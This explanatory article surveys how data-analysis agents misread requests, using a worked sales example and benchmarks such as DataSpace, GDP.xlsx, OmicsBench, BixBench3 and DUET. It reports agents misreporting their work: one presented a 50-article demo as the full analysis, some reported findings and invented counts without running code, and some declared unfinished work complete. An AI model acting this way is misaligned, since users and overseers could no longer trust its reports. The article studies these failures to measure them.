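# How data-analysis agents misread what users ask for, and how the errors are measured

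## What a data request specifies, and what counts as misreading it

A data-analysis agent is a language model that runs code or queries on data, reads the results, and repeats this until it delivers an answer or a file. Firms use such agents so that staff can query databases and spreadsheets in ordinary language. *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) describes one that OpenAI built for its employees, on a data platform with more than 3,500 internal users and about 70,000 datasets. A user might ask which pairs of New York postcodes have the least predictable taxi journeys, and the agent finds the tables, writes the queries and reports a finding.

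A data-analysis agent misreads a request when the request states what the user wants and the agent pursues or delivers something else. For example, it might report gross revenue to someone who asked for net, or explain how to edit a file to someone who asked for the edit. Agents also fail in more ordinary ways, such as when scripts crash, files go missing or sums come out wrong, but they can misread a request even when their code is correct.

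The word "misreading" comes from human reading and needs some care when applied to agents. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) sort agent errors into errors of observation, understanding, decision-making and action execution, and they stress that these labels describe observable behaviour and imply no human-like mental state. In the same sense, an agent "understood" a request if the plan in its trace matches the request. The trace is the full record of the agent's steps, including code, tool calls and their results.

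### How the agent works

Anthropic's documentation for its agent software describes how an agent handles a request. The model receives the request and a list of tools, which are functions it can call, for example to read a file or run a script. It replies with text, tool calls, or both. The software runs any tool calls and returns the results to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model replies without calling a tool. That reply is the final answer. Unless a developer adds a check, nothing in this cycle compares the answer with the request, so the run can end with an answer that doesn't cover everything the user asked for.

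A data-analysis agent typically reads the request, inspects the data (file names, column headings, a few sample rows), plans a computation, runs code, reads the results and answers. In their survey of such systems, *Towards Reliable AI Data Scientists*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) divide the work into perception, planning, execution, verification and repair, and note that agents return to earlier stages when needed. OpenAI's agent does this when an intermediate result looks wrong. If a query returns zero rows, it looks for the faulty filter or join (a join matches rows from two tables) and tries again.

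*OGDA* (Zhang, Tsang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that consults an index of what the files contain before opening any of them, and prints one of its runs step by step. The question came from KramaBench, a benchmark of 104 analysis tasks over about 1,700 real files. It asked for the amount of calcium in a sediment core at the point where a measure of dust was smallest, with any tie going to the row with the lowest wet-dry index. The agent's search of the index found nothing, so it listed the five files available, opened the likely one, read the first rows and picked three columns by position. Two rows tied for the least dust, with tie-break values of 2688.5 and 2689.0. These were ages, because the agent had picked one of the sheet's several age columns instead of the wet-dry index. In the next step, the agent identified the mistake and printed all 30 headings. Using the right column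 changed the calcium figure from 197,141.4316 to 207,878.8774 ppm, the correct answer. The run took 11 steps. The agent was looking for the right quantity throughout, so the error was in handling the data rather than in reading the request, and the odd tie-break values in the output revealed it.

### An example request and its parts

Suppose a user opens a workbook of sales data and writes: "Give Q3 net revenue for each of the four regions, excluding returns and internal orders, and write the figures into the Summary sheet. Leave the other sheets alone." Internal orders are sales from one part of the company to another. The data, in thousand euros, are these:

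| Region | Gross revenue | Returns | Internal orders | Correct answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| North | 420 | 20 | 50 | 350 |
| South | 310 | 10 | 0 | 300 |
| East | 280 | 30 | 40 | 210 |
| West | 190 | 5 | 15 | 170 |
| Total | 1,200 | 65 | 105 | 1,030 |

No order counts as both a return and an internal order, so the correct figure is gross revenue minus both.

Gomm, de Rijke and Hulsebos (2026), in *Open Tabular Insight Extraction*, split what a person wants from data into a data need (which entities, which period, which boundaries), a methodological need (which operations to apply) and an output need (how to present the result). Their scheme covers requests for knowledge and leaves out requests to produce an artifact. Spreadsheet users often want both at once, as in the example, so a somewhat finer division is useful:

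- Scope: the population, time period and items that the request covers. Here, Q3 and the four regions.
- Target quantity: the measure that the request asks for. Here, net revenue.
- Output type: the kind of thing to deliver, such as a number, a list, a chart, a written finding or a changed file. Here, four figures in a changed file.
- Report or change: whether the agent should only tell the user something or should also alter a file. Here, "write" calls for a change.
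- Constraints: conditions in the request that the work or the answer must satisfy. Here, the two exclusions govern the calculation, and "leave the other sheets alone" governs the edit.

The parts overlap a little. The exclusions are constraints, but they also define "net" for this user, since "net revenue" by itself often means revenue with only returns subtracted.

Developers work with similar lists. Zhang and colleagues prompt OGDA to preserve the question's population, filters, measure, period and units exactly. Even with this instruction, misinterpretation of the task was the largest category among the KramaBench questions on which OGDA lost credit, at 32%.

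An agent can lose each part of the request at a different step of the loop. The table lists the main ways to misread the example and a step where each could plausibly happen.

| Misreading | Part lost | Step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent delivers three regions, or only the total. | Scope | Reading the results: a short table passes as complete |
| The agent reports revenue for the whole year. | Scope | Planning: the period never enters the plan |
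| The agent reports gross revenue. | Target quantity | Inspecting the data: a column headed "Revenue" holds gross figures, and the plan adopts it |
| The agent writes a paragraph about which regions are doing well. | Output type | Answering |
| The agent explains how the user could fill in the Summary sheet. | Report or change | Answering: it never calls a tool that changes the file |
| The agent deducts returns and keeps internal orders in. | Constraint | Planning: one of the two exclusions never enters the plan |
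| The agent tidies up another sheet while it is editing the file. | Constraint | Running code |
| The agent edits a protected sheet late in a long session. | Constraint | Any later step, once the first message has lost its hold |

The best evidence on where agents go wrong comes from *DataSpace* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 410 questions that each require a complete table as the answer. Grok 4.5, the strongest of the six models compared, got 66.34% right. The researchers used the traces of 136 of its failures to classify each by the earliest error that the agent never corrected. Another model proposed each label and a human researcher checked it. In 31 cases the agent had misunderstood the task: 17 concerned the output, the entities or what each row should represent, 13 concerned a condition, comparison, period or population, and one concerned an ordering or answer constraint.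 In 71 cases the error arose when the agent wrote out its answer, and in 60 of those it had the correct result internally but submitted it with columns added or missing. Only five failures began in the computation.

So in three quarters of the failures, the agent went wrong either in interpreting the question or in writing out the answer. Li and colleagues use the label "intent" only for the group of 31. The 60 column errors are also misreadings in the broader sense, because the agent didn't deliver the table the question called for, but how much they matter depends on the user. The benchmark marks a table wrong for one extra column, while OpenAI's evaluation of its own agent allows extra columns that do not materially affect the answer. Any user would count a missing region in the Summary sheet as a failure, whereas an extra column would only be a nuisance.

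### Misreading and its neighbours

A wrong figure in the Summary sheet can have causes other than the agent misreading the request. The request may have been incomplete, the code may have had a bug, or the agent may have taken its data from the wrong place.

An underspecified request leaves out something the agent needs, so that more than one reading is reasonable. If the user had written only "Give Q3 net revenue for each region", an agent could reasonably have included internal orders. Many gaps are harmless. *Are We Asking the Right Questions?* (Gomm, Wolff and Hulsebos, 2025) gives the example "What is the average summer temperature in Copenhagen?" The question doesn't specify the years or define summer, but the sensible options are few and a user can reasonably leave the choice to the system. "What is the average temperature?" leaves out the place, and there is no conventional default.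 The example request also doesn't specify the year, but the agent can infer it if the workbook covers only one. When a request is unclear, OpenAI's agent asks for clarification. If nobody replies, it uses a default, such as the last seven or 30 days for a question about business growth.

Researchers who classify agent failures generally distinguish misunderstanding a request from lacking information that the request left out. Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) put them in separate categories in *AGENTRX*, and the checklist in *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026) makes the same distinction when an agent pursues a wrong objective. The distinction determines who has to fix the problem, because reading a request more carefully cannot recover a condition that nobody wrote down. It also limits what a benchmark score can show. In the 15 datasets that Gomm and colleagues examined in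 2025, only a small fraction of the questions had a single verifiable reading, so a mismatch with the reference answer may mean only that the agent chose a different reasonable reading.

An execution error occurs when the agent understands the request but computes or codes it wrongly. In the example, the plan deducts both returns and internal orders, but a faulty join then counts some of West's orders twice. *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (2026), which tests agents on questions that span several databases, reports a real case. An agent's search for the text "MALE" also matched inside "FEMALE", so the code mislabelled gender.

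Choosing the wrong table is a misreading only if the request said which table to use. If a user asks about Q3 orders without naming a sheet, and the agent reads an outdated draft with a similar name, the agent has not contradicted anything in the request. People also have trouble choosing between similar tables. One OpenAI employee complained of spending "tons of time" working out how such tables differ, since some include logged-out users and some do not.

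A wrong filter is the hardest error to classify. Suppose the figures for North, East and West are too high by exactly the value of their internal orders, while South, which had none, is correct. One agent could produce these figures because it planned to exclude only returns. Another could have planned both exclusions but filtered for "internal" where the sheet has "Internal", which removed nothing. The first agent misread the request and the second made a coding error, but both write the same four numbers into the Summary sheet, so the errors can be told apart only from the trace. If the trace contains no plan, just a query with the condition missing, it may not show which error occurred.

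Published classifications divide such cases differently. Zhang and colleagues count a wrong population or subset as misinterpretation and a wrong filter as a fault in the analysis design, though a wrong filter gives the agent the wrong subset. Li and colleagues, working from traces, attributed 13 failures to a misunderstood condition or scope and two to incorrectly applied filter logic. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) classifies violations of explicit constraints as wrong strategy and output in the wrong format as an execution failure, although a user may have stated the constraint and the format in the same sentence.

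Judge models, which are language models that label failures or grade answers, have trouble with the closely related distinction between incorrect plans and incorrect implementations. For *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?*, GPT-5 labelled 31% of the wrong answers as incorrect plans and 57% as incorrect implementations. Given the same traces, GPT-5.4 labelled 42% as incorrect plans and 44% as incorrect implementations. The two models' agreement on these labels, corrected for chance, was between 0.42 and 0.46 on a scale where 1 is perfect. An incorrect plan is a broader category than a misreading, since an agent can know what the user wants and still choose a bad method, but any count of misreadings that depends on separating plans from code is subject to some of the same uncertainty.

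### Why the error is hard to notice

Zhou and colleagues call a run a "silent failure" if it ends without an error message but produces an incorrect or incomplete result. Many coding errors are silent too. Xu and colleagues list joins that multiply rows, misapplied filters and unhandled empty values among the mistakes that can invalidate a result without warning. But coding errors sometimes leave a visible sign, such as an empty table or an age where an index should be, and an agent that reads its own results can act on it.

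A misreading often leaves no visible sign of error. If the agent reports gross revenue by mistake, the code still runs, the table has four rows, the amounts are plausible and the total adds up. Rechecking the arithmetic confirms the result because the agent checks it against its own plan, which already contains the mistake. Zhang and colleagues write that the answer to the wrong question "may be internally consistent".

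The user can't easily catch the error either, because they asked for figures they didn't already have. OpenAI's agent summarises its assumptions next to each answer and links to the query results, which helps users who read them. Someone who opens only the Summary sheet sees a figure for each of four regions under the heading "Q3 net revenue", and would have to check the code to find out that the figures still include internal orders.

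## Answering only part of the question

If an agent fills in only two of the four regions on a summary sheet, the user will probably notice the gap. An omission is much harder to notice when the user doesn't know how long the answer should be. A property manager who asks which leases will change soon and gets a list of six can't tell from the list that three are missing.

An answer can be incomplete in three ways:

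- The agent leaves out members of a set, as in the list of leases.
- The agent skips a part of the request. For example, it works out the regional figures but never writes them into the sheet.
- The agent computes a result on a portion of the data and presents it as the result for all of it. The table then looks complete, but the figures in it are wrong.

This list describes answers but not their causes. An agent that delivers six of nine leases may have misread the request, or it may have understood it and stopped searching too soon.

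### Recall and precision

Researchers measure a set's completeness using two quantities from the study of search engines. Recall is the share of the correct items that the answer includes, and precision is the share of the items in the answer that are correct.

Suppose the agent in the sales example reports only North at 350 and South at 300. Both figures are right, so precision is 2/2, or 100%. The correct answer has four regions, so recall is 2/4, or 50%. Anyone who adds up the sheet will get 650 instead of 1,030. If the agent instead reports all four regions correctly but adds a fifth row for the company's online shop, which isn't a region, recall is 100% and precision is 4/5, or 80%.

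An agent can easily get a perfect score for missing nothing by returning every row in the file, or for including nothing wrong by returning only the item it is surest of. A test of completeness therefore has to penalise extra items as well as missing ones.

### A benchmark that requires the whole set

*GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026) describes a benchmark of 70 spreadsheet requests from 13 fields, including construction, healthcare and finance. Professionals wrote each request as they would put it to a colleague, and each comes with one complete workbook or CSV file. The median file has about 3,600 filled cells and the largest has more than 300,000. Fifty-eight of the requests don't contain the word "tab" or "sheet", so the agent usually has to work out where to look. It has a terminal, the usual spreadsheet libraries and up to an hour. A judge model grades the text of the final answer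 and can open the file to check the answer's claims.

The judge applies a rubric, which is a list of criteria, each of which an answer either meets or fails. The 70 rubrics contain 791 criteria, about 11 per task. A completeness criterion requires every member of a set, and an exclusivity criterion forbids anything outside the set. Thirty-nine rubrics contain both, so an answer to one of those tasks passes only with 100% recall and 100% precision. Most of the other criteria require a particular fact, require correct details for the items the answer includes, or forbid a specific mistake, such as giving amounts in pounds instead of dollars.

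Garre and colleagues rank models by strict pass rate, the share of attempts that meet every criterion in the rubric. They tested 20 configurations, each a model with a particular reasoning setting, and gave each one five attempts per task. Gemini 4 Argon came first with 38.3%, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 30.3% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 with 29.1%. None of the others exceeded 25%, and the median was 19.3%. With only 70 tasks, the standard error of the top score could be as large as 5.8 percentage points, so the exact order is uncertain.

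The benchmark's developer, Surge AI, publishes current scores on a page that also ranks models on its *DAYJOB*, a set of tests built from long professional assignments. For spreadsheets, the page lists the same 20 configurations with the same scores as at launch. It has no results for newer models such as Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra.

These scores don't measure how often agents fail at ordinary office questions. The professionals began with workflows in which AI models had already failed them, so the tasks are harder for models than a random sample of spreadsheet questions would be. Failed attempts also aren't all incomplete answers. In the 29 of 70 tasks that require calculations with several dependent steps, an agent can find everything it needs and still get a number wrong. Garre and colleagues don't report how many attempts failed on completeness criteria, but they do examine four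 failures closely.

### The rent task

One request was for a table of "tenancies with discounts ending or actionable breaks". A break is a clause that lets a party end the lease early. Nine tenancies qualified, six because a discount was due to end and three only because the tenant had a break. Muse Spark 1.3 listed only the six with discounts ending, so its precision was 6/6 and its recall was 6/9, or 67%.

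The evidence for the three missing tenancies was on another tab, BreakClauses. A filter on that tab hid one of them, but this can't explain the failure, because the other two were visible and code that loads the tab also reads hidden rows.

Garre and colleagues classify this as a retrieval failure, meaning that the agent didn't find evidence that was in the file. A misreading of the request would explain the answer just as well. A tenancy could qualify in two ways, and every missing tenancy qualified only through the second, an actionable break. An agent would have produced the same list if its plan had dropped the words "or actionable breaks", or if it had looked for breaks on the main tab, found none and stopped. In the second case, the trace would mention breaks, but the published account covers only the answer, so the cause is still unknown.

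### The data-dictionary task

A data dictionary lists each field in a dataset, with its code and what its values mean. In another task, the user wanted the codes and values that identify patients who had not left home for over four weeks, or who had arthritis, or both. The table shows a shortened version of the rubric, with the result for an attempt by GPT 6 Astra.

| What the answer must do | Type of criterion | Result |
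| --- | --- | --- |
| Give no housebound codes beyond the correct eight | Exclusivity | Met |
| Give all eight housebound codes | Completeness | Failed |
| Give the right value for all eight | Completeness | Failed |
| Point out that the baseline form has no arthritis field | Required fact | Failed |
| Give no arthritis fields beyond the correct two | Exclusivity | Met |
| Give both arthritis fields | Completeness | Met |
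| Give the right value for both | Required fact | Met |

The answer contained three of the eight housebound codes, each with the right value, so precision was 100% and recall 38%. The five it missed included the fields that directly flag a patient as housebound, one on each of three forms. All eight codes were in the same dictionary, so the agent didn't need to find another tab.

In this case the agent probably understood the request. It addressed both conditions, looked in the right place and returned the right kind of code, but stopped before finding all the codes. It may still have misread part of the request, looking for fields about leaving the house in the past four weeks and passing over fields that record being housebound in general.

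The criterion about the baseline form requires the agent to state which fields were absent. Garre and colleagues include it because a helpful colleague would volunteer this information. The user never asked for it, so an agent that leaves it out has not misread the request.

Only one of the four failures shows directly what the agent was looking for. A user asked about products awaiting certification, and a pending certification was acceptable only if a particular party was handling it. GPT 6 Astra recommended two products and wrote that the workbook didn't identify who was handling the certification. Another tab did, and it showed that only one of the products was cleared. The agent had therefore understood at least that part of the task, but it hadn't searched the whole workbook. Because it missed that tab, it recommended one product too many, an error in the opposite direction from the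 one in the rent task.

### How severe strict grading is

Under strict grading, the data-dictionary answer fails, although it met four of the seven criteria. An agent can do well on each criterion and still have a low pass rate. If a rubric has 11 criteria and an agent meets each one 95% of the time, independently of the others, it meets all of them in 0.95^11, or about 57%, of attempts. Rubrics in GDP.xlsx have from three to 30 criteria, so on the same assumptions the agent would pass 86% of attempts on the shortest rubric and 21% on the longest.

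Criteria are rarely independent. In the data-dictionary task, an agent that misses a code fails both the criterion requiring all eight codes and the one requiring all eight values. The same number of failed criteria causes fewer failed attempts when the failures occur together. With 11 criteria, each met 95% of the time, the strict pass rate would be 95% if all the failures fell in the same attempts, and 45% if no two failures shared an attempt.

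The calculation also treats every criterion as equally hard. Suppose an agent always meets ten of the criteria but meets the eleventh, which asks for the complete set, only 45% of the time. It meets 95% of criteria on average, but its strict pass rate is 45% and every failure is an incomplete answer. So we can't tell from a score of 38.3% how close the typical attempt came or what it was missing.

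An agent could earn a good deal of partial credit while telling the user very little. About a third of the criteria in GDP.xlsx only forbid an error or set conditions on items the answer includes, and an empty answer meets nearly all of these. Strict grading avoids this problem. It suits requests like the rent task, where a manager who doesn't hear about three possible departures may plan on income that won't arrive. It is less suitable when most of the list would still be useful to the user.

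### Missing and surplus genes

Incomplete answers are common in these hand-picked examples, but they may not be the main way that agents get a set wrong. *OmicsBench* (Shaked and Nagisetty, 2026) tests agents on biological data, where the answer is often a list of genes. Its 97 tasks are based on published studies and divided into 662 subtasks. The agent receives the subtasks one at a time in a continuous session, and software scores each answer from 0 to 1 against a key. In one subtask, the agent must list the 15 genes whose activity is most raised in a certain type of kidney cell, using a specified comparison and cut-offs. The 12 models averaged between 0.43 and 0.57 when they got no feedback on their answers.

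Shaked and Nagisetty examined every attempt that scored below 0.7 on a sample of 150 subtasks. A judge model, Claude Opus 5, compared each of these attempts with the answer key and assigned up to five labels from a list of 13 failure modes. The most common problem for every model was set selection, in which the agent submitted far more or far fewer results than the subtask required. It made up 25% to 71% of the labels, depending on the model and the software running it.

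Those figures include answers that were too long, so on their own they are a poor measure of incompleteness. A second analysis separates the two problems. The judge model wrote a sentence describing how each failed answer differed from the correct one, and software grouped similar descriptions. Among the attempts that fell into a group, 37% to 55% contained too much and only 4% to 12% too little. These ranges exclude Grok 4.3, which often wrote its answers from memory without analysing the data. The groups cover 42% of the failed attempts, and the balance may differ among the rest.

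The 4% to 12% is also an undercount of answers with missing genes, because it covers only one type of error. The subtask asked for the genes that appeared in two datasets at a stated cut-off, and the agent filtered each dataset more strictly than that before comparing them, leaving almost none. Other omissions are in a group of errors that Shaked and Nagisetty describe as the agent using its own criterion. This group accounts for a further 22% to 34%. Some agents in it tested only candidate genes they had listed themselves, so they could not find any others. Others added extra cut-offs that removed genes belonging in the answer.

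Few of these omissions come from stopping a search too early. The agent that filtered too strictly had gone through all the data and then discarded correct results. The subtask stated the cut-off, so the agent departed from the request, whether it overlooked the cut-off or replaced it with one it used out of habit. The agent that wrote its own list did search too little, but that was because its method was never meant to cover the whole dataset.

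The surplus answers are harder to interpret. In one large group, the subtask asked for the few genes that set each group of cells apart, and agents returned the same fixed number of top-ranked genes for every group. Some of these attempts may be reasonable responses to an underspecified request, even though they look like misreadings, because "few" isn't a number and the benchmark instructed agents to choose the most reasonable interpretation without asking for clarification. The judge model also had access to the correct list, which would make a longer one look more clearly wrong than it would without that access. When the judge labelled the same attempts twice, its labels agreed fairly well (0.76, corrected for chance), but Shaked and Nagisetty did not compare them with human judgements.

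### Skipped parts and unused data

An agent is more likely to skip whole parts of a request when the request asks for several things. *BixBench3* (Koch, Wassie and colleagues, 2026) gives agents 20 research projects. For each project, the agent gets the raw data behind a published biology study, instructions on which methods to use, and a list of at least four files to produce. The projects require 138 files in total. A project's score is the share of its files that match the published results closely enough. The best of 13 models, GPT 5.6 Sol, averaged 0.48.

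A judge model labelled the failures in each run. It used the label "premature termination" for runs in which the agent stopped before writing every required file. This label was about twice as common in the lowest-scoring group of runs as in all runs, and only one of the 65 highest-scoring runs received it. The label covers both agents that ran out of time or turns, which has nothing to do with how they read the request, and agents that declared the work complete when it wasn't. The second group had an explicit list of files, so they may have read it correctly but lost track of it or misjudged their progress.

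Models also skip deliverables outside biology. In *GDPval*, a benchmark of 1,320 work tasks from 44 occupations, the most frequent weakness was failure to follow instructions, and the Gemini and Grok models tested often left out required files.

A second label in BixBench3, "incomplete data", applies when the agent analysed fewer samples, conditions or features than the prompt specified, even if the smaller analysis ran without trouble. Koch and colleagues report that the label was more common among the lowest-scoring runs but don't give its overall frequency. The prompts were detailed, so simple misunderstanding seems unlikely to explain most cases. Agents may have cut down the work because they had large datasets and a 24-hour limit. Average scores were 0.37 on projects with less than 50 GB of raw data and 0.10 on those with more than 100 GB, but the study doesn't connect the label with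 the size of the data, so this explanation is conjecture.

When an agent does only part of the work, it matters whether it tells the user. The prompts in BixBench3 required a methods file that disclosed any skipped steps and partial outputs. A user who reads there that the agent processed only six of ten samples can decide whether to use the incomplete result or ask for the rest.

Koch and colleagues are also more lenient about small omissions than the spreadsheet benchmark is. They combine recall and precision into an F1 score, which is twice their product divided by their sum. They multiply this by measures of how well the columns and values agree, and a file passes if the result is at least 0.8. They chose this threshold after experts had rated how well 25 of the agents' files preserved the biological meaning of the originals. If an agent reported three of the four regions in the sales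 example, all with correct figures, its recall would be 75%, its precision 100% and its F1 score 0.86. That answer would pass under their rule and fail under a completeness criterion. The threshold makes sense for a table of thousands of genes, where a few missing rows rarely change the conclusion, but it makes less sense for a table with four rows, where one missing row is a quarter of the answer.

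### A sample presented as the whole

An incomplete answer is most misleading when the agent uses only part of the data and doesn't say so. Lee, Ji and colleagues (2025) observed this in *VIDEE*, in a small study of the coding agent Claude Code running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model long since replaced by newer ones. They gave the agent 2,000 news articles and ran ten sessions with requests such as listing the topics that dominated the coverage or analysing media bias.

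In one session the agent started a long analysis of the articles. While it waited for the code to finish, it did side work, including writing a demonstration script that processed only 50 of the articles, or 2.5%. The accumulated text then exceeded the context window, which is the amount of text the model can take in at once. After that, the agent presented the demonstration's output as the full analysis and declared the task complete.

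This agent had evidently understood the scope of the request, because it had begun the full analysis. It later confused the demonstration with the real run. The user got the same result as if the agent had read "these articles" as "some of these articles", but a clearer request would not have prevented the error.

In another session, the agent was counting how often people and organisations appeared in the news. As a shortcut, its code joined all 2,000 articles into one text and cut it off at a million characters, which left only 500 to 700 articles. The agent had loaded every article, so it again intended to cover them all, and this is best described as an execution error. A name that appeared evenly throughout the articles would get only about a quarter to a third of its true count. Even the ranking of names could be wrong, because the cut kept the first articles in the file rather than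 a random selection.

In three of the six sessions that called for a multi-step analysis, the agent reported findings without ever running its code. In one status report, it invented counts of 156 mentions of Anthony Fauci and 132 of Kamala Harris. Lee and colleagues note that the reports looked professional and were easy to read, so a user could not have told from them that the code had never run.

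Ten sessions with one older model can't show how common such substitutions are today, but similar errors have appeared in other tests. An agent on the benchmark DAComp based its analysis on 9,073 records instead of 11,838, and one on IDA-Bench submitted only 20 rows. An average computed on three quarters of the records may be close to the right value, which makes the omission harder to spot, while a total will usually be too low. A user can catch missing records by comparing the number analyzed with the number in the file, if the agent reports both.

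## Returning the wrong kind of output: trends for figures, advice for edits

An agent can cover all four regions and use the right measure but still return the wrong kind of output, which the user can't use. Sometimes the problem is in the reply itself, such as a description of a trend when the user asked for figures. Agents also give advice about a file when the user wanted it edited, or edit it when the user only wanted advice.

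### Trends, lists and bare numbers

The table shows three such errors on the sales data, in thousand euros.

| Request | Right answer | Wrong kind of output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "What was Q3 net revenue in each region?" | 350, 300, 210 and 170 | "North leads, South is close behind, and East and West trail." |
| "What share of gross revenue was returns or internal orders?" | 14.2% | North 16.7%, South 3.2%, East 25.0%, West 10.5% |
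| "Why does East end up so far behind South?" | East loses 70 to returns and internal orders and South only 10, which accounts for 60 of the 90 between them. | A table of gross revenue, returns, internal orders and net revenue for both regions |

Every answer in the right-hand column is true, but a user can't fill in a summary sheet from "North leads". The list of four shares can mislead, because a user who averages them gets 13.9%, which gives West as much weight as North even though North sells more than twice as much. The last answer contains every number the user needs but leaves them to do the analysis they wanted from the agent.

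### Findings without the expected figures

Hasegawa, Sampat and colleagues (2026), in *Data Analysis in the Wild*, compared findings written by agents with findings written by experts. They used six public datasets that came with official reports, on subjects such as radon in Canadian homes and weight-loss surgery in California, and drew 56 target insights from the reports. Two agent designs then explored the data and wrote 12 insights per run. With no question from a user, both designs posed their own, answered them with code and used the answers to think of new ones. The researchers ran them with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o, all older than today's strongest models.

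GPT-4o, acting as judge, compared each target with the closest insight the agent had written. For more detail, the researchers sampled 280 pairs and had GPT-4o rate from 1 to 5 how closely the agent's insight matched the target in topic, argument, names or entities, and numerical values. Both designs did relatively well on topic. High ratings were less frequent for argument and entities, and no insight scored 3 or higher on numerical values. Hasegawa and colleagues don't say which of the four models wrote the sampled insights.

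They conclude that the agents can't accurately calculate and present specific values. The result doesn't show that the agents misread a request, since no user had asked them for any figure. But an inability to calculate doesn't fully explain it either. When the same four models were asked direct questions about government data, using the calculation module from one of the two designs, they got between 39% and 53% of the individual questions right. Agents with that success rate should sometimes match an expert's figure if they are calculating the same thing.

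The published examples suggest that often they were not. In one target insight, 23.7% of tested homes in Manitoba exceeded the radon guideline. An agent calculated this share as 23.67%, but included it in an insight that appears beside a different target, about Ontario. That target was that more than 10% of homes exceeded the guideline in 13 of 36 health regions, a count the agent's insight didn't include. A dataset supports far more figures than any report includes, and an agent without a question can't know which ones the experts picked.

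In an example closer to the first row of the table, the experts had written that people aged 60 to 79 had the highest average levels of a pollutant, at 140 nanograms per gram of lipid. The agent wrote that levels were "significantly higher" in older groups and gave no number. Its answer still scored 0.71 overall for agreement with the target, more than the 0.64 for the insight compared with the Ontario target, which contained several figures. An overall score for similarity of meaning can therefore be fairly high even when an answer gives a trend in place of a figure.

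### Numbers without the interpretation

Lei, Meng and colleagues (2025) describe the reverse error in *DAComp*. One of the benchmark's 100 open-ended analysis tasks concerned students with suicidal thoughts and called for a profile of those at high risk. The agent selected the right students and correctly calculated averages and percentages for them, such as their levels of academic and economic pressure. But it then "merely listed the numbers again" instead of describing what these students have in common, as a profile would.

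The agent may have misread the word "profile", which in data work can also mean a table of summary statistics. On that reading, the agent did the task. Or it may have read the request correctly but failed to write what was needed. Lei and colleagues classify the case as an interpretation failure, by which they mean a failure to interpret the results, not the request. Such failures made up about 20% of the total across four models, while errors in execution and calculation made up 59%. The category also covers problems other than a wrong output type, such as the agent's failure to include a safety disclaimer in the same case.

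Two agents can score about the same for accuracy on the benchmark but differ widely in insightfulness, which rewards valid conclusions drawn from the results. OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, both released in 2025, scored 29.5 and 30.3 out of 100 for accuracy, but 24.0 and 41.5 for insightfulness. Lei and colleagues call o3's pattern "calculator behavior". The insightfulness gap was smaller on the Chinese version of the benchmark, but Gemini still scored higher.

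Partial credit can hide this kind of error. One task in the benchmark asks for a comparison of four sales regions and advice on where to expand. The part on market penetration gives one point for defining and calculating the rate, two for correct values, and one for at least three valid conclusions. An agent that returned only a correct table would get three of the four points without explaining what the figures mean for the expansion.

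### Why "How do I...?" is often a request for an edit

Suppose a user opens an assistant inside the sales workbook and types, "How do I create a formula that subtracts returns and internal orders?" This is literally a request for instructions, but most users who write it probably want the formula added to the sheet. People often phrase requests as questions, as in "Can you close the window?" Many also learned to ask for spreadsheet help from colleagues or strangers who had no access to the file and could only explain what to do. An agent that has the workbook open and a tool for editing it can add the formula itself.

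Making the edit also works reasonably well if the agent has guessed wrong, because a user who only wanted to learn the formula can click on the cell and read it. If the agent only explains the formula, a user who wanted the edit still has to make it. The user is more likely to mean the question literally when it mentions no particular cell or data ("How does SUMIF work?") or when they say the formula is for a different file.

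### A learned rule against giving advice

Gao, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *DUET*, present a training method that produced an explicit rule about such questions. The method improves two agents together. A solver attempts the tasks, and a grader inspects the results. Each has a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before any request. For spreadsheet tasks both prompts start out empty, and training proceeds in rounds:

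1. The software picks a batch of training tasks. After two attempts at every task, it favours those whose scores have recently changed the most.
2. The solver attempts the tasks.
3. The grader opens the resulting workbooks, scores each attempt and writes a critique that cites evidence from the file.
4. A third agent reads the critiques, the workbooks and the history of earlier revisions, and then revises one of the two prompts.

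The third agent revises the grader's prompt in odd rounds and the solver's in even rounds, so the researchers can connect a later change in performance to one revision. It doesn't see an answer key, and the underlying models stay the same. The researchers do use a small set of tasks with known answers to choose the best version of each prompt and decide when to stop.

The grader and the solver are meant to learn from each other. A better grader writes more useful critiques, and a better solver makes subtler mistakes, which the grader must learn to catch. Gao and colleagues tested this on a set of long finance questions by measuring how often the grader preferred the better of two answers. Training the grader against a fixed solver raised this rate only from 67.9% to 68.8%, while training both raised it to 75.0%.

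The spreadsheet tasks came from SpreadsheetBench, a benchmark where every request calls for an edit to a workbook. The first rule in the solver's learned prompt is to "deliver the edited workbook, not advice". Under this rule, questions such as "How do I create a formula that...?" and "What formula should go in G4?" are requests to make the change. If a user asks for a macro, a small program that automates steps in a spreadsheet, the solver may include one in its reply but must also carry out the steps itself. It must not ask for permission when the target is clear, and a run that only explains or supplies code counts as a failure even if the code is correct.

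Gao and colleagues also trained a prompt on GDPval tasks whose deliverables include an Excel file. The prompt contains a related rule that anything the user needs must be in the workbook, not only in the chat reply.

With Claude Opus 4.8 as the solver, accuracy on the SpreadsheetBench test tasks rose from 72.6% with an empty prompt to 84.7% with the learned one, or about 38 more of the 315 tasks. The same kind of training raised GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy only from 62.2% to 62.9%. Two existing methods that revise only the solver's prompt, without training the grader, achieved most of the gain for Opus, reaching 81.6% and 82.8%.

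### What the rule says about how common the error is

The 12-point gain was measured for the whole prompt, which also includes instructions to inspect the sheet before editing, check the written values afterwards and leave unrelated cells alone. Any of these could have raised the score, so we can't tell from this result how much the rule against advice contributed.

The rule is some evidence that the error occurred during training. The third agent was told to base its revisions on the attempts it had read, so at least a few of those attempts probably ended with an explanation or a question and no edit. The grader's learned prompt describes such a run, in which an agent worked out the right values, stopped to ask for clarification and left the workbook unchanged. But the third agent was also told to search the web for current practice before revising, so part of the rule could have come from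 what it found. The prompt also doesn't show how often the error occurred, because it would look much the same after two such failures or 20.

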